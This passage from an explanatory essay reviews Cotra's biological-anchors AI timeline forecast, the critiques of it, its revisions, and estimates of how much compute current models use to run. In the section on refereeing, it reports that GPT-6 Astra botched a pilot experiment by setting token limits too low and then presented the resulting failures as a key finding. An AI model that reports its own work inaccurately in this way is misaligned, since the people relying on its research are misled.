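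To test how robust the date was, Alexander changed several inputs at once. He dropped one anchor and reweighted the others, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, and slowed the growth of GDP and the fall in hardware prices. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, with the computing requirement halving every 18 months. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some changes delayed the date while others brought it forward, so the test could not show how much any one input mattered.

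Alexander was lukewarm about the report. He said it had influenced his opinion at least slightly, mainly because human inventions tend to come within a few orders of magnitude of their natural counterparts and because he found Shulman's account of hardware convincing. The forecast date was also close to what he already believed, so he had little reason to change his mind.

Two other written reviews focused on the trends in computing prices and algorithms. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated the rates of improvement in prices and algorithms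 as fixed, though they were uncertain.

### Cotra's revised timelines

In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her own dates for transformative AI earlier. She now gave it a 15% chance by 2030 instead of 2036, and a 50% chance by about 2040 instead of 2050. She raised her estimates to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most of AI research might be enough, because the resulting AI researchers could quickly build the rest. A system for AI research could be smaller and could learn mostly from short tasks. A dollar also bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. None of these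 reasons concerned the brain figure.

Unlike the other changes, the later scaling result, under which data grows in direct proportion to parameters, delayed the forecast date by raising Cotra's estimate of the data needed. A reader found it odd that a discovery about how to train networks more efficiently should delay AI. It did so because Cotra fixed the size of the network by reference to the brain and then asked how much data a network of that size needs. If she had fixed a level of performance instead, the same discovery would have made the date earlier.

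Another reader used the same result to question the step from brain to AI. An animal can't double its experience without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. Evolution may therefore have built brains larger than would be efficient if data were cheap, and an AI company with plenty of data could match them with a smaller network. If so, Cotra's network is too large even if Carlsmith's figure for the brain is correct. Others answered that people choose what to learn and get more out of each example, so a smaller network might not learn as fast.

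Cotra has since moved her dates earlier again. In response to another forecaster's numbers, she indicated a 25% chance by about 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, compared with roughly 5% and 10% in the 2020 model. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because the newer one is for a milestone well short of an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

### Which inputs were wrong

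By 2026 Alexander thought a forecast centred on the 2050s was no longer plausible. In his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he looked for the error using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's successor model. Crox compared the assumptions with figures from Epoch AI, which had data from 2020 to 2025 that Cotra and Davidson lacked.

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. They left out the growing length of training runs, which added somewhat to the total. Their large error was in how quickly algorithms would improve. They expected the same computation to become about 1.3 times as effective each year, but Epoch AI's figure was 3.0 times. Over five years, the first rate gives an almost fourfold improvement and the second about 240-fold, which is 65 times as much. A tenfold error in the brain figure would change Cotra's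 neural network anchors by almost exactly the same factor.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mainly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of six image classifiers. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less training computation than the 2012 one to reach the same accuracy, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built.

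According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that measured progress differs by as much as tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The classifiers' task was easy, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. Cotra's adjustment made the error worse but did not cause most of it, because a halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, still far below 3.0.

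Physical computing power grew about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms raised the growth in effective compute to 10.7-fold a year. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. That may be a slip, because he gives the same number for the actual growth in physical computing power. After 2025, the trends in Cotra's model multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year for the medium-horizon anchor.

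The table shows how much the growth rate affects the date when effective compute would reach the 3×10^34 FLOP of the medium-horizon anchor. It starts from the 10^23 FLOP that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives for training GPT-3 in 2020, and leaves out the model's ceilings on spending and algorithmic progress.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Year it reaches the anchor | Year if the brain figure is ten times higher |
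|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2049 | 2053 |
| 3.6-fold | 2041 | 2044 |
| 10.7-fold | 2031 | 2033 |

The first row gives a date near Cotra's original median, and the last gives one near the dates that many forecasters now predict. The growth rate alone can account for the difference. Faster growth also makes errors in the brain figure matter less, because a tenfold error shifts the date by less than two years when effective compute grows tenfold every year.

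Alexander says that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. That is true only if the ceiling on total algorithmic progress, a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor, is raised too. At Cotra's rate, algorithmic progress reached that ceiling in about 2040, several years before the computing power for that anchor became affordable. At the measured rate, it would reach the ceiling in little more than six years and then stop, so the forecast date would barely change.

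### Whether the brain figure was wrong too

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* does not list the brain figure among the forecast's errors. Alexander thinks the anchors fit well with AI's progress since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. He also says that the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, falls near the average of all six, so removing the others would hardly change the forecast.

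This is an impression of fit rather than a measurement. Epoch AI's data measure how fast the supply of effective compute grew, but not how much transformative AI needs. Even a known arrival date would test only the combined requirement and could not confirm each input separately. For example, if the brain figure were ten times too high and the horizon about 60 times too short, the two errors would cancel.

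Some evidence suggests the combined requirement was too high. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But in one detailed recalculation from 2025, the faster growth moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Also cutting the training requirement from 10^36 to about 2×10^32 effective FLOP moved the date to about 2030.

That cut came from an estimate that AI systems in late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute, so the starting point determines the requirement for full automation. Both the 2.5% and the millionfold gap are guesses. If they are right, the requirement was several thousand times too high, but the calculation doesn't show whether the brain figure, the horizon or the data estimate was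 responsible.

Alexander also treats the shortest horizon as ruled out. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had found that these systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds and were moving from tasks that take hours towards tasks that take a day, but could not yet replace people in general. But METR measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in each piece of training data. If a system trained mostly on short predictions can do a day's work, that is, if anything, evidence that short horizons are enough. No one had yet trained a system with the 10^31 FLOP of the short-horizon anchor, either.

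Some forecasters no longer use the brain to estimate how much computing power AI will need. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, still uses effective compute in its newer model, but it estimates the amount needed to automate coding by extending METR's measurements of coding tasks. One of its members has said that biological anchors could also be used for this estimate.

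### How the objections held up

The record supports the objections to Cotra's trends. Hobbhahn correctly identified which input was off and in which direction, with two more years of data than Cotra had. Nostalgebraist was wrong that cheaper hardware was the weak point, but right that the result could depend on one or two thinly researched numbers. Yudkowsky's test against the methods of 2006 also pointed to algorithmic progress, though he offered it as a reason to distrust any steady rate.

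If current expectations hold, Yudkowsky was also right that the forecast date was too late. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before 2050. So far, deep learning has succeeded. AI systems have gone well past GPT-4, which counts against his suspicion that a scaled-up GPT would stall at about that level. But developers have also changed their training methods, so this doesn't cleanly test the exact design he had in mind.

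Forecasters still dispute whether the paradigm has changed. Around 2024, developers began to improve results by letting models do more computation before answering. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats this as a noticeable change in the trend, but too small to undermine a forecast that spans 12 orders of magnitude. A critic of the retrospective replied that this was the change Yudkowsky had predicted, because GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the last. Another reader thought the new method mattered less than the critic suggested, because long computations soon cost more than hiring a person.

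Davidson's model could not have predicted such a change. In the framework Open Philanthropy published, developers reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up current methods, and all better algorithms count as extra effective compute. The framework can accommodate a new method that does more with each FLOP, but it is poorly suited to one that moves much of the computation from training to use, because it measures progress mainly by training.

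The central objection, that the brain's computation doesn't help predict how much AI needs, remains untested. An arrival date near 2030 would fit a requirement close to the medium-horizon anchor, but it would also fit Yudkowsky's claim that any such match is a coincidence. Alexander says it is hard to tell whether the weighted average of anchors worked as intended or was lucky.

The same critic thought the anchors discredited the method regardless of the date they produced. The evolution anchor consists almost entirely of computation by creatures like nematodes, which suggested to the critic that the estimates were no longer relevant to the question. The critic also pointed out that rough estimates work only when each input is roughly right. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. Cotra's inputs were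 uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Averaging six anchors also does not help if none of them is relevant to the answer.

### Whether Open Philanthropy relied on it too much

In the later dispute, Yudkowsky blamed the funder, Open Philanthropy, more than Cotra, arguing that an organisation chooses whose opinions to sponsor. He said he had explained in 2021 why the analysis was wrong, with roughly no effect on the organisation. He would not have objected if it had published the model with a label saying it was obviously wrong but somebody might build on it.

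Kokotajlo said that he had built on Cotra's work. At the time, he changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that a method that can produce 2030 as easily as 2050 must reflect its user's intuitions. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but said that working with the model had changed his.

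Other defenders said the forecast had been reasonable for its time. Many people in the effective altruism movement, to which Open Philanthropy belonged, then expected AI even later. Cotra had noted that some of her advisers expected it sooner, and she changed her view within two years. Karnofsky had said in 2021 that the organisation published the model as a draft for comment and never promoted it as authoritative. He described it as one tool for thinking about timelines, and his own median estimate was about 2060.

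A reader of Alexander's retrospective suggested that social pressure might have determined Cotra's forecast. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the reader argued, she would have adjusted something else until the answer sounded respectable. The reader noted that she had attributed her 2022 revision mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events, and that it moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander answered that she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress to work from and that most of her other inputs had proved accurate. But her 2022 revision changed several other assumptions, so in 2020 she could have forecast an earlier date. Cotra acknowledged pressure in both directions, since changing her mind too much could hurt her reputation, while most of her friends expected AI soon.

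There is little public evidence of how much the forecast affected Open Philanthropy's grants. Cotra wrote in 2022 that her new, sooner dates should in theory shift money towards AI risk from causes such as preventing pandemics. In practice they did not, because even under the old dates the organisation had wanted to spend more on AI risk than its staff could find and evaluate grants for. She expected the new dates mainly to affect how urgently she and others tried to recruit people to the field.

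## What the running costs of current AI systems show

Most of the forecasters' dispute was about training, but Carlsmith's figure is for running a program that already exists. By 2026 AI systems could do many things that only people could do in 2020, so it is possible to check the figure without neuroscience. If a program does a task using less than 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^15 is enough for that task.

Carlsmith's three example tasks are programming for an hour, refereeing a *Nature* paper in a week, and getting a perfect score on the six-hour Putnam exam. He chose the first two before OpenAI published its GPT-3 results. In a note on the refereeing task, he wrote that it was perhaps debatable whether GPT-3 could already do it, depending on one's opinion of peer review.

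### How AI does on the three tasks

The Putnam competition is the cleanest test, because it has new problems, a time limit and thousands of human scores. In December 2025 the company Axiom got the problems from an official proctor after each part of the exam had begun. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), its program AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems within the exam time and the other 4 afterwards. It wrote its solutions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so they met a stricter standard than human graders apply.

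Eight complete solutions are worth 80 of the 120 points. The best of the 4,335 students got 110 and the median student got 2, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). AxiomProver narrowly failed by Carlsmith's definition, because it needed a few more days for the other four problems. Newer systems are much stronger at mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark that includes research-level problems, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Such a system could probably get a perfect Putnam score in six hours.

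There is no single agreed test for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real-world programming tasks, in June 2026, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Its successor, Fable 5.1, leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 on the software index described in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but that index has no human baseline. Testers at Latent Space ran more than 20 billion tokens through Astra before its release and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

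None of these results was measured under Carlsmith's one-hour limit. The closest timed result is from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for operating ordinary computer programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took about 40 minutes on each task and scored 72.6%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. AI now seems able to solve many complex software problems within an hour, but not every problem one might choose.

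Refereeing is the hardest of the three to score, because a review has no answer key and referees often disagree. The closest measurement comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's research work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work, which are both bad signs for their ability to referee.

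*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A good referee would catch that error in someone else's paper. But the average referee misses things too, and criticising a paper may be easier than doing the research, so it remains unclear whether AI can do this task.

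### The arithmetic for an open model

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't calculate how many FLOP/s the models use. The Chinese company Moonshot AI does publish the size of Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026 for anyone to download. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them to process each token. It divides many of its parameters into 896 "experts" and sends each token to 16 of them.

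Each active parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 104×10^9 ≈ 2×10^11 FLOPs per token

Kimi K3 needs 10^13 FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens per second, a plausible speed for one user. That is a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, which the model would reach only at almost 5,000 tokens per second. At human reading speed, roughly five tokens per second, it needs 10^12 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of what Cotra had allowed.

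This sum leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares a new token with earlier ones. Its cost can grow with the length of the context, which for Kimi K3 can be a million tokens. The designers kept this growth down. In 69 of the 93 layers the model uses what SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, lists as linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size. The other 24 layers look back at every token. If each of them handles an earlier token as 7,168 numbers, with one multiplication and one addition per number to compare it and the same again to use the result, a full context adds:

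24 × 4 × 7,168 × 10^6 ≈ 7×10^11 FLOPs per token

That is more than three times the computation needed for the parameters. The true amount depends on details of the design, but even if it were ten times higher, one copy producing 50 tokens per second would use less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

Running many copies at once raises the total much more. If a system makes 100 attempts at a problem and keeps the best one, the total includes the computation for all 100. The same applies to 100 agents that divide up the work.

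| How Kimi K3 runs | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at human reading speed | 5 | 10^12 |
| One copy at a typical speed | 50 | 10^13 |
| One copy with a million tokens of context | 50 | 4×10^13 |
| 100 copies with short contexts | 5,000 | 10^15 |
| 100 copies with a million tokens each | 5,000 | 4×10^15 |

AxiomProver is a real system that may come close to the last two rows. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 7 million tokens in 110 minutes for the first problem, 6 million in 185 minutes for the second and 8 million in 165 minutes for the third. Together, those times are longer than the whole exam, so the program must have worked on several problems at once. The average is about 800 tokens per second for each problem. Working on six problems at once would bring the total to 4,800 tokens per second, which would take 10^15 FLOP/s with a model the size of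 Kimi K3. The size of the model inside AxiomProver is not public, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, the Putnam result can't be counted as a task done on a small fraction of Carlsmith's figure.

Each of his tasks has a time limit, so one can also treat 10^15 FLOP/s as a budget of computation for the whole task. That budget allows Kimi K3 about 17 million tokens for the hour of programming, 100 million for the six-hour exam and 3 billion for the week of refereeing. A system may exceed 10^15 FLOP/s for a few minutes, such as when it reads a long document, and still finish well within its budget.

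### What can be inferred about closed models

Prices put loose limits on how much computing power closed models use. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task across nine sets of benchmark tests. At $40 per million output tokens, $26.54 buys at most 660,000 tokens, or about 250 per second over 45 minutes. To reach 10^15 FLOP/s at that speed, the model would have to use 2 trillion parameters for each token, about 20 times as many as Kimi K3 uses.

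Input tokens cost only $8 per million, though. If all the money was spent on those, Fable 5.2 processed about 1,200 tokens per second and would need 400 billion active parameters to reach 10^15 FLOP/s, which is a plausible size.

Counting two FLOPs per parameter can also underestimate running compute. Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", presumably meaning that it passes each token through some of its layers more than once. Each extra pass adds compute without adding parameters. So the running compute of the best-scoring systems is unknown, unlike that of Kimi K3. I don't know how much that matters, but a single copy of a closed model probably uses within a factor of ten or so of Kimi K3's compute.

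### One chip in 2020 and one now

Kimi K3 was tested on chips including Nvidia's H200, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The H200 does about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, compared with about 10^14 for the V100 of 2020, and newer chips are faster. Carlsmith's figure for the brain is therefore within the peak speed of a single chip.

One H200 chip can do enough arithmetic per second to run 100 copies of Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second, but its memory is too small to hold even one copy. At four bits each, the model's parameters take up 1.4 trillion bytes, about ten times the chip's memory.

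Moving the parameters to the processor is a further obstacle. To produce one token for one user, the hardware fetches about 5×10^10 bytes of parameters and does 2×10^11 FLOPs with them, or four FLOPs per byte. An H200 can do about 200 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so it would be idle 98% of the time. Companies get around this by serving many users together, so that each parameter fetched is used for all of them. Carlsmith's idealised computer leaves out most of the difficulty of running current models.

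### Where published comparisons disagree

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Carlsmith's figure was too high. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he called 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI needs. He thought the brain has at most 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, and noted that a gaming graphics card, the RTX 4090, can do about as many operations. A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, an essay about how many copies of a human-level AI could run at once, also preferred 10^14 to 10^15.

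One reader of Byrnes's essay accepted 10^14 events per second but estimated that running them on a graphics card would take 10^17 FLOP/s. Because these cards also perform the multiplications by zero, the model would need 10^15 synapses updated 100 times a second. Another reader, a computer engineer, multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates per second to get 6.8×10^16. The engineer equated this with 17 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but the 68 trillion bytes of synaptic weights seemed to the engineer a bigger problem.

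Both of the higher figures include computation for idle synapses, so the earlier dispute about those synapses also applies to real hardware. Byrnes answered that a programmer could model neurons in groups, for example using one unit for a cluster of 100. Kimi K3 is at least an example of a program that does useful cognitive work without simulating any neurons.

Byrnes also compared GPT-3 with the brain directly. He guessed that two passes through GPT-3 take a tenth of the FLOPs that the brain's language areas use in 0.3 seconds, and that the two do roughly the same amount of useful thinking. The first reader recalculated the figures as 8×10^11 FLOPs for GPT-3 and between 3×10^11 and 3×10^12 for the language areas, which is no clear difference. In the reader's view, the brain's real advantage is that it learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the data. Both versions of the comparison depend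 on a guess about how much useful thinking GPT-3 and the brain each do, as did the comparison between image classifiers and the visual cortex.

### What current systems still cannot do

One general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems and summarise research on the same running compute, which makes it harder to argue that the next desk job must take a hundred times more. A chess program that beats every human provides almost no evidence about the compute needed for law or biology. Even for a general model, success at three tasks would prove little about the rest of what a brain can do.

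The models still fail many tasks, however. In Epoch AI's test of November 2026, Hong found that none of six models met the standard the organisation expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The test is somewhat biased against the models, because Epoch AI removes tasks they have mastered. Hong and colleagues explain that it had dropped a task on making basic charts after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try.

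Results for freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, that an AI agent completes at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a share of 15.8% for the best agent, up from 2.5% when the index began.

A more basic gap is in learning from experience over long periods, which people do all the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that the models learned from experience.

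None of these tests covers physical skills. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but his definition leaves out interacting with the physical world and with other people. A model's ability to write good code is no evidence of how much compute surgery or tennis would need, and robots remain well short of people at such tasks.

### Too little compute or the wrong software

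None of these failures shows that 10^15 FLOP/s is too little, since one copy of Kimi K3 uses only about 1% of that. Even if a system used all of it and failed, the failure would only show that that system's program isn't good enough.

Some of the failures also look like problems of training. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own experiment was a lapse of judgment, and nothing suggests that it lacked computing power. The inability to learn from experience is an even clearer case. Updating a model's parameters as it works would double or triple the FLOPs per token, bringing one copy of Kimi K3 to about 3×10^13 FLOP/s, but developers lack a method that makes such updates reliably useful.

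The missing abilities may still require much larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8×10^12 parameters, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. But a model that used 10^14 parameters for every token, at two FLOP per parameter, would need only 2 × 10^14 × 5 = 10^15 FLOP/s to process five tokens per second, the speed of a human reader.
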